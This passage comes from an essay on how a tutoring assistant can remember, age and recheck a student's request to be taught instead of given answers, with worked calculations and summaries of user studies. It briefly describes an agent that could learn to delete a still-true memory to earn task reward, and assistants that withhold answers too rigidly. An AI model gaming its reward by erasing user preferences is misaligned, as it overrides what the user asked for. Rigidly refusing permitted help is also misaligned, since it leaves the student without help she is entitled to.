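A system could instead watch how the user behaves. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, do this for five features of a conversation: tone, length, emotion, density of information and formality. After each turn the system scores every feature and updates two averages. Let p_t be the score at turn t. The sliding-window average covers the last W turns and weights them equally,

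SW_t = (p_{t−W+1} + … + p_t) / W,

while the exponential average includes every turn so far, with older ones counting for less and less,

EMA_t = β · EMA_{t−1} + (1 − β) · p_t.

The system uses a blend of the two, λ · SW_t + (1 − λ) · EMA_t, where λ is between 0 and 1.

Nobody has applied the rule to learning preferences, but an example can show what it would do. A request for guidance scores 1, a request for an answer scores 0, and the settings are W = 5, β = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The student has asked only for guidance since September. Then she makes five hurried requests at work, followed by five from her problem set.

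| | Sliding window | Exponential average | Blend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the requests from work | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After one | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| After three | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| After all five | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| After five from the problem set | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

The sliding window detects sudden changes, and after five requests it no longer includes any from September. The exponential average is suited to gradual changes, such as a student coming to want guidance on two requests in five over the term. The window's estimate would then fluctuate widely, because any five requests might include none of that kind or four of them. The exponential average would settle near 0.4 and vary only about half as much.

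The gap between the two averages can also signal a change. Sun and colleagues divide it by a measure of how much the averages normally vary, and when the result passes a threshold, the system rewrites its description of the user. Here the gap is widest after the fifth request from work, so the rule has detected a change of task, even though the student's wish to learn statistics hasn't changed.

The evidence for the method is limited. Sun and colleagues found that adding it to existing memory systems improved results, but they measured how closely the replies matched reference answers to questions about past conversations. One system scored 22.4 with the full method and 19.5 when the preferences stayed fixed after the first five turns. In their demonstration, the method responds when a user who has been asking for jokes says, "I have a serious task now", and asks for more detail, but any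 assistant that reads that message should respond too.

The averages also change only when the user writes something. If the student doesn't open the assistant between the exam and the middle of January, they all stay at their December values.

### Letting confidence fade with time

A system can allow for silence by letting its confidence in a preference decay. Suppose it is 90 percent confident in September that the student wants teaching, and that without any statement from her it would have put the chance at 30 percent. These are the illustrative figures from the earlier calculation. Let the gap between them halve every 60 days. After t days, the system's confidence is

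c(t) = 0.3 + 0.6 × 2^(−t/60).

After 120 days the gap has halved twice, to a quarter of its original size, so confidence is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. It never falls below 0.3, because a statement too old to be informative should leave the system as confident as it would be if the user had said nothing.

This formula is exact if a wish to be taught is equally likely to end on any day and, once it has ended, equally likely to return on any day. With these numbers, someone who has the wish has about a 0.8 percent chance of losing it on a given day. That may be a fair description of people changing their minds, but a course ends on a particular day. Suppose the student's exam is on day 90.

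| Days since she asked | Smooth decay | Allowing for the exam date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 89 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 91 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 120 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The smooth curve is too low the day before the exam, when she is revising hard, and too high the day after. If the assistant guided her whenever its confidence was above one half, it would stop on day 95, which is about right only because the half-life happens to suit a course of this length. The same assistant would keep guiding her for more than eleven weeks after a two-week module ended, and in a September-to-June course it would stop before the new year. A different half-life would only change when these errors occur. The "just answer" she typed at work is a worse case, because with a 60-day half-life it would still have nearly its full strength when she opened her problem set that evening.

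A smooth curve can still be accurate on average. Suppose 1,000 people asked to be taught 120 days ago. A quarter of them are still on their courses and want guidance 90 percent of the time, while the rest have finished and want it 30 percent of the time. The group average is 45 percent, as the formula predicts, but nobody in the group wants guidance 45 percent of the time. A developer who checked the system only against averages would miss this error.

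Letting a stored preference decay over time therefore suits only cases where the student changes her mind without warning. The assistant has to learn about an exam date or a deadline from the student or from something she mentions, and it has to judge her skill from her work.

### When she keeps asking for the answer

Suppose the student asks for ten answers and no hints over two weeks. She may have stopped wanting to learn. She may want to learn as much as ever but fail to act on it, like the chess players who pressed their button more and more often. Or she may have mastered the topic, in which case the answers save her time without setting back her learning.

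More data of the same kind won't separate these explanations. Suppose a student who has lost interest asks for the answer nine times out of ten, and so does a student who is giving in to temptation. The chance of ten such requests in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, for both, so seeing them shouldn't change the odds the assistant gives to each explanation. A hundred requests wouldn't help either, although their average would show a steady preference for answers.

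If a student has only lapsed but the assistant takes her ten requests to mean that her preference has changed, she loses the stored preference when she needs it most. The assistant then gives her answers more readily, she gets used to them, and her next ten requests seem to confirm the decision. In the Turkish experiment, students' requests depended heavily on which tool they had. But an assistant that treats every run of such requests as a lapse will keep reminding someone whose course is over about a goal she no longer has.

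Training a system to manage its own memory could make the first mistake more likely. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when to add, update or delete memories. Deletion was meant to stop outdated memories from piling up. The agent learned from a reward that came at the end of each task and depended partly on how well it had done. Such a reward makes sense when the user wants a correct answer. But if developers trained a tutor the same way and counted a solved exercise as success, a memory like "prefers to be taught" would make the reward harder to earn, and the agent could learn to delete it while it was still true.

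Other details can distinguish the explanations better than a count of requests. A student who has mastered standard deviations will ask for those answers but still want hints on confidence intervals, and she will notice if the assistant makes a mistake. One who is lapsing will tend to ask for answers to the hard exercises, late in the evening, and may get similar ones wrong when she tries them alone. If her course has ended, the exercises will probably stop, and her requests will come from outside the course. An assistant can see these differences only if it looks at what she was working on as well as what she asked for.

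An assistant can also respond to a pattern of requests for answers without first deciding what it means. *Help Helps, but only so Much* (Aleven, Roll and colleagues) describes the Help Tutor, which gave students feedback on how they were seeking help while they worked in a tutoring program. In a classroom study, the feedback led students to use the available help more deliberately. The program could assume that everyone using it was there to learn, but someone who keeps asking a general assistant for answers may have already finished the course.

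## How should an assistant save, apply and recheck the preference?

The table compares how six assistant designs handle the student's September request, "teach me, don't just give me the answer," in three later situations. She needs a formula at work one day in November, opens her problem set that evening, and wants a confidence interval in January, after the course has finished.

| Design | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it causes |
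|---|---|---|
| Forget after each conversation | Guiding questions at work and in January | A solution to her problem set, on any evening when she forgets to ask for hints |
| Apply everywhere until she changes it | The unwanted solution that evening | Guiding questions at work and in January |
| Tie to a subject or project | Guiding questions about most of her other tasks | By subject, a question about the formula at work. By project, a solution when she asks outside it |
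| Tie to hours | Guiding questions during the working day | A solution when she studies at lunch, and a question when her manager needs a figure at eight in the evening |
| Set an expiry date | Guiding questions in January | Solutions during her revision, if the exam moves to a later date |
| Ask again each time | Both, if her reply matches what she wanted when she planned ahead | An interruption with every request |

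Forgetting the preference favours answers in practice, because assistants tend to give them unless someone asks them not to. A general instruction to hold back may not change this tendency. Teo and colleagues also tried telling their models to step in only if truly necessary, and got similar results.

Saving the preference by project separates her job from her coursework better than saving it by subject, because her job and coursework both involve standard deviations. In *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), three participants trying out a panel for adjusting an assistant's replies wanted this kind of separation, with different settings for each tab, chatroom or type of conversation. Time of day is a less precise guide to what she is doing, though it would suit someone who studies at the same time every day.

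An expiry date doesn't help her in November, but it is the only one of the three limits that reliably works in January, even if she sends no messages over the holidays. A project with an end date would therefore cover most of her cases. The assistant would need to ask only about requests it can't classify, such as five numbers she pastes into an ordinary chat.

### An entry with a reason and an end

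Suppose that in September the assistant asks whether she means the whole course, and when it finishes. She mentions a closed-book exam on 11 December. Instead of "prefers to be taught", the system can then save this:

*Wants hints before solutions on exercises for her introductory statistics course. Reason: she will have to solve similar ones alone in the exam. Saved 12 September. Ends after the exam on 11 December; then ask once whether to keep it.*

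The table shows what each version would probably lead an assistant to do.

| Request | "Prefers to be taught" | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| September, from her problem set: the standard deviation of five waiting times | A hint or guiding question | A hint or guiding question |
| November, at work: "formula for the standard deviation of column B" | Perhaps a question about what the formula should measure | The formula, because a spreadsheet column isn't a course exercise |
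| That evening, from her problem set: another exercise | A hint, unless the system has dropped the note after her hurried requests | A hint, because the exam is still ahead |
| January: a confidence interval | A guiding question | One question about whether she still wants hints, then the interval if she doesn't |

Knowing the reason helps the assistant handle cases that neither of them thought of in September. If she needs the square root of 5 halfway through an exercise and the exam allows calculators, the assistant can give it to her. If she drops the course in October, the assistant can see that the exam no longer matters, although the end date is still two months away.

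Even with the longer entry, the assistant still has to guess whether unexplained numbers in an ordinary chat are homework. Models may also overlook the extra details. Labels for evidence, scope and status added little to HabitusMem's accuracy, and the models in PairPref kept applying preferences when circumstances made them unsuitable.

But an ordinary program can enforce some of the limits without a model's judgement. It can compare today's date with 11 December and stop adding the entry to the prompt once the exam is over. It can also restrict the entry to conversations in the statistics project. The model then has to interpret only the subject and the reason.

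All this adds one extra question for her in September. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested a similar approach, in which people do some work early to save work later. Their system, FENCE, lets people choose once which kinds of information an assistant should keep out of its memory, and make exceptions case by case. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting entries afterwards. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and preferred setting a rule upfront to managing each disclosure.

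That study was small and concerned privacy, where a rule can reasonably last for years. Someone who doesn't want an assistant to remember her health problems this month probably won't want it to next month either. But a wish to be taught statistics naturally ends, so a standing rule for it needs an end condition.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

Let p be the chance that the user wants teaching now, L the cost of spoiling a learner's problem, W the cost of delaying someone who needs an answer, and c the cost of asking. If the assistant gives the answer, it spoils a learner's problem with probability p, so the expected cost is pL. If it teaches, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it asks, it pays c and then gives the right kind of help. It should therefore ask when

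c < min(pL, (1 − p)W),

and otherwise choose the cheaper of answering and teaching.

The illustrative values here are L = 4, W = 3 and c = 0.5. L is larger than W because she can't unsee a solution, but she can usually get a withheld one by sending one more message.

| Situation | p | Answer, pL | Teach, (1 − p)W | Ask, c | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, on her problem set | 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Teach |
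| January, if confidence has decayed for 120 days | 0.45 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 0.50 | Ask |
| November, after she mentions her meeting | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.85 | 0.50 | Answer |

With these numbers, the assistant answers when p is below 0.125, teaches when it is above about 0.83, and asks in between. That middle range is so wide that the assistant would question every user it knew nothing about if 30 percent of requests came from people who want guidance.

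The mistake is using the same L for every request. A spreadsheet formula gives away little of what a statistics course teaches, so L might be only 0.4. The expected loss from giving the formula, pL, then can't exceed 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking, so asking is never worthwhile. The assistant should give the formula unless p is above about 0.88, when teaching has the lower expected loss. It needs to ask only when a reply would give away something she might have wanted to work out.

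Repeated questions also become more annoying. Suppose c starts at 0.5 and doubles each time the assistant asks on the same evening. At p = 0.45, the first two questions are worth asking, at 0.5 and 1, but c would be 2 for the third, more than the 1.65 expected from simply teaching. Asking her once, before she starts, whether she is practising tonight would be better. If her reply covers ten exercises, c works out to 0.05 per exercise.

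Asking early also makes her reply more reliable. The rule works only if her reply shows what she wants, but offering her a hint or the answer when she is stuck at ten o'clock at night tempts her to abandon her plan. At the start of the evening, she is more likely to choose according to it.

When she isn't in a hurry, the assistant can often avoid asking which she wants by giving a hint and offering the answer. For the waiting times, it could suggest subtracting the mean from each value and add that she can have the result if she'd rather. If she wants to learn, she loses nothing. If she wants the number, the hint adds one short message, a loss of, say, 0.5. At p = 0.45, the expected loss is therefore 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.28, which is less than the loss from asking first. A W of 3 is appropriate when even a short delay matters, or when an assistant would go on questioning her.

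Her own work is useful evidence too. When Teo and colleagues showed the models a student's complete attempt and whether its answer was right, the models stepped in on 54 percent of problems instead of 90 percent, and on fewer than 3 percent of those the student had solved alone. A chat assistant can't see what she writes on paper, but if she pastes in half a solution, that is a better reason to give a hint than any note saved in September.

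Memory can lead an assistant to ask too little. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested personal agents (assistants that carry out tasks) on proposals that a user had either accepted or never acknowledged. In two agent systems running a Qwen model, turning memory on cut needless requests for confirmation by 24 and 12 percentage points, but made the agents 14 and 11 points more likely to act on proposals the user hadn't accepted. With a DeepSeek model, the agents still asked for needless confirmation in 68 and 89 percent of cases. An assistant that has inferred that a student prefers to be taught could similarly treat that preference as something the student agreed to, so it should confirm the preference once before relying on it.

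### How much do learners want to decide?

In *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Wu, Tang and Ericson (2025) asked 15 beginners to work on Python problems with a help button that did nothing. When a student pressed it, a researcher asked why, tutored the student past the difficulty, and asked what help an ideal tool would have given. The researchers then asked the students who should decide on the help a tool gives. They also interviewed ten instructors and surveyed 172 students in an introductory course.

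In the survey, 22 percent wanted to set the level of help on their own, and 49 percent wanted to set it with suggestions from the system. Another 25 percent wanted the system to decide, as long as they could override it. Only 3.5 percent wanted to leave the decision entirely to the system. Six of the ten instructors favoured a system that decides and lets students override it.

A saved preference can satisfy most of these people. The student chooses the default in advance, the assistant applies it, and she can override it at any time. It also suits the four of the 15 interviewed students who didn't want to decide every time they needed help. Two others worried that they might lack self-discipline and abuse their control, a fear that would lead someone to ask for hints in September. But the study measured what people wanted, so it can't show which arrangement would have taught them more.

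All ten instructors said they would need to hear from the student before choosing the right help, even though they had screenshots of the student's code. One suggested first finding out whether a student likes making choices, then offering as many as the student wants. Another said that most students want the full solution quickly for homework, but that before an exam they are more willing to use features that help them learn. The statistics student's entry gives the exam as her reason, but her problem sheets are homework, and she may just want to finish them.

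Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested HelpCoach, a tool that asks students what help they want while they work. It checks whether each message to a chatbot identifies the concept the student is struggling with and the kind of help they want. If either is missing, a form suggests options for both before the student sends the message. The kinds of help include an example, a hint, a check of the student's work and the answer. Students can skip the form, and it stops appearing when their questions are specific enough.

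Forty university students learned web programming in the experiment. All had some training in asking for help, and half also had HelpCoach. Right after the tasks, the HelpCoach group had improved by 1.9 points on a six-question test and the others by 1.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. A week later, the HelpCoach group was still 1.9 points above its starting score, while the others were only 0.3 above theirs.

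The difference after a week was large and statistically significant, but it is based on 30 students. Three of the 20 students with HelpCoach didn't return, compared with seven of the 20 without it. The HelpCoach group also started slightly lower, at 3.0 points against 3.5, which left it more room to improve.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. Jin and colleagues expected specific questions to bring more limited help, but the chatbot's replies were no better targeted in the HelpCoach group, and in both groups it often gave more than students had asked for. Students may have benefited from having to identify what they didn't understand. If so, an assistant that asks only "hint or answer?" would miss most of the benefit, and "which step are you stuck on?" would be a better question.

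The experiment gives some idea of how many interruptions people tolerate. The form appeared for 40 percent of questions, and students skipped it for 8 percent. They generally didn't find it distracting, although one complained, "Sometimes I just want a quick syntax question answered". In an earlier classroom trial, the prompts appeared with every other message, and some students found them annoying once they no longer needed them.

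### What happens when the assistant won't give in

Students who can't override an assistant may use a different one. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), 132 students on an introductory Python course worked through three programming tasks with one of four assistants built on GPT-4o. Two assistants only asked guiding questions, and two gave brief, direct explanations. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other had access only to the chat. None was meant to give a complete solution.

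Twenty students, or 15 percent, said they had also used another chatbot, and 17 of them gave inadequate guidance as a reason. Use of another chatbot was highest, at 23 percent, among students whose assistant asked questions and could see their work. It was 9 to 15 percent in the other groups, and the differences could easily have been due to chance. All the students had agreed to take part in a study of the assistant, so students who aren't being observed might leave it more readily.

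Students also rated the questioning assistant that could see their work lowest for helping them finish the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The questioning assistant that couldn't see the problem and code needed about 11 messages from the student per problem, while the others needed four or five. Seeing the student's work therefore saved a lot of typing, but it didn't make an assistant that only asked questions feel more helpful.

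The low ratings don't show that the questions taught less. When students later explained one of the bugs, 48 and 50 percent of those who used the two questioning assistants showed full understanding, compared with 61 and 67 percent of those who got direct explanations. These differences weren't significant either. Eastwood and colleagues also tested understanding right after the tasks, which may have been too early for any benefit of the extra effort to appear.

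Still, the students who left show the risk of withholding answers too firmly. If an assistant refuses her Tuesday evening request outright, the student may turn to a general chatbot, which probably has no record that she wants to be taught and will usually solve the exercise. She may also not come back for the next one. Reminding her once and then giving the answer gives her less reason to leave.

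### Would ratings reward teaching?

Developers could use people's ratings of replies to decide how an assistant should save, apply and recheck the preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected ratings from 87 people on replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, a model wrote one reply with nine memories drawn from the person's own conversations and another without any. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

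| Instruction to the model | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked memory less as the model used it more freely, and even with the most cautious instruction, they only slightly preferred replies with memory to replies without it. The researchers chose questions where memory changed the reply substantially, so the figures don't describe ordinary conversations. The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the reply with memory more often than the one without when Claude Opus 5 wrote both, and much less often when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

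Automatic judges chose replies with memory much more often than people did. When people had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memory 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, as a judge, chose it 67 percent of the time, and a model designed to score replies chose it 81 percent. A developer who relied on such judges could end up with an assistant that applies "prefers to be taught" at work because the judges reward any sign of personalization.

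Human ratings would avoid that problem but might create the opposite one. The researchers fitted a model that predicts which reply a person will prefer,

P(prefers the reply with memory) = σ(b + w·x),

where x lists the differences between the two replies, w gives each difference a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The two largest weights were for headings, at 0.646, and relative length, at 0.571. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length multiplied the odds that someone preferred a reply by e^0.571, or about 1.8. The relevance of the memories came next, with a weight of 0.386.

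A good hint, such as "What do the differences from the mean add up to?", is short and has no headings, so people would probably rate it below a neatly formatted solution with every step explained. The study didn't compare hints with solutions, and people may have preferred longer replies because they were more useful. But they judged single replies before they could find out what they had learned, and the Python students' ratings suggest that questions tend to get lower ratings. Ratings collected this way would probably favour answers over teaching.

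One person's rating is also weak evidence. When ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same reply only 68 percent of the time. So the assistant shouldn't delete the student's preference because of a thumbs-down on one guiding question. It would learn more by asking at the end of an evening whether she had the right amount of help, and by seeing how she does on the next exercise without help.

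### Will she ever look at the entry?

Most memory controls depend on the user finding a mistake and correcting it. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to do this under Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. There seems to be no published count of how often people open or edit their list of memories.

The closest figures count requests that users made in conversation. Dash and colleagues studied 80 ChatGPT users, 25 of whom had asked for at least one of their memory updates. The other 55 may have checked their settings, which the data wouldn't show, but most probably never actively managed their memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* contrasts the small share of updates that users requested with OpenAI's help page from around February 2026, which read, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

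Some users don't know that an assistant may have saved preferences they could check. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Several believed that memory lasted only as long as one conversation, and one was unsure whether the feature existed. Even a participant who did AI research had never used it. The interviewees wanted to review, edit and sort what an assistant remembers, but they may have been saying so for the first time because an interviewer had asked.

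The assistant should mention the saved preference when it uses it, for example by adding to a hint, "You asked for hints first until your exam. Want the answer instead?" A student who thinks a new chat clears everything won't look for an old preference when the assistant questions her in January, and will just be irritated. The reminder lets her correct the preference on the spot, even if she doesn't know the settings page exists. Mentioning it once an evening is probably enough.

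People differ in how closely they want to supervise an assistant's memory. In interviews about AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, while another cared more about being able to mark entries as outdated or wrong. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots that people design for comfort, wanted to block a memory and restore it later.

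That last option would suit the statistics student. During a hectic week in November, she could pause the preference until the weekend without having to explain it again. After the exam, the system can switch the entry off and ask her once whether to keep it. If she ignores the question, it should stay off. If she signs up for a second statistics course in February, she can switch it back on and set a new end date.
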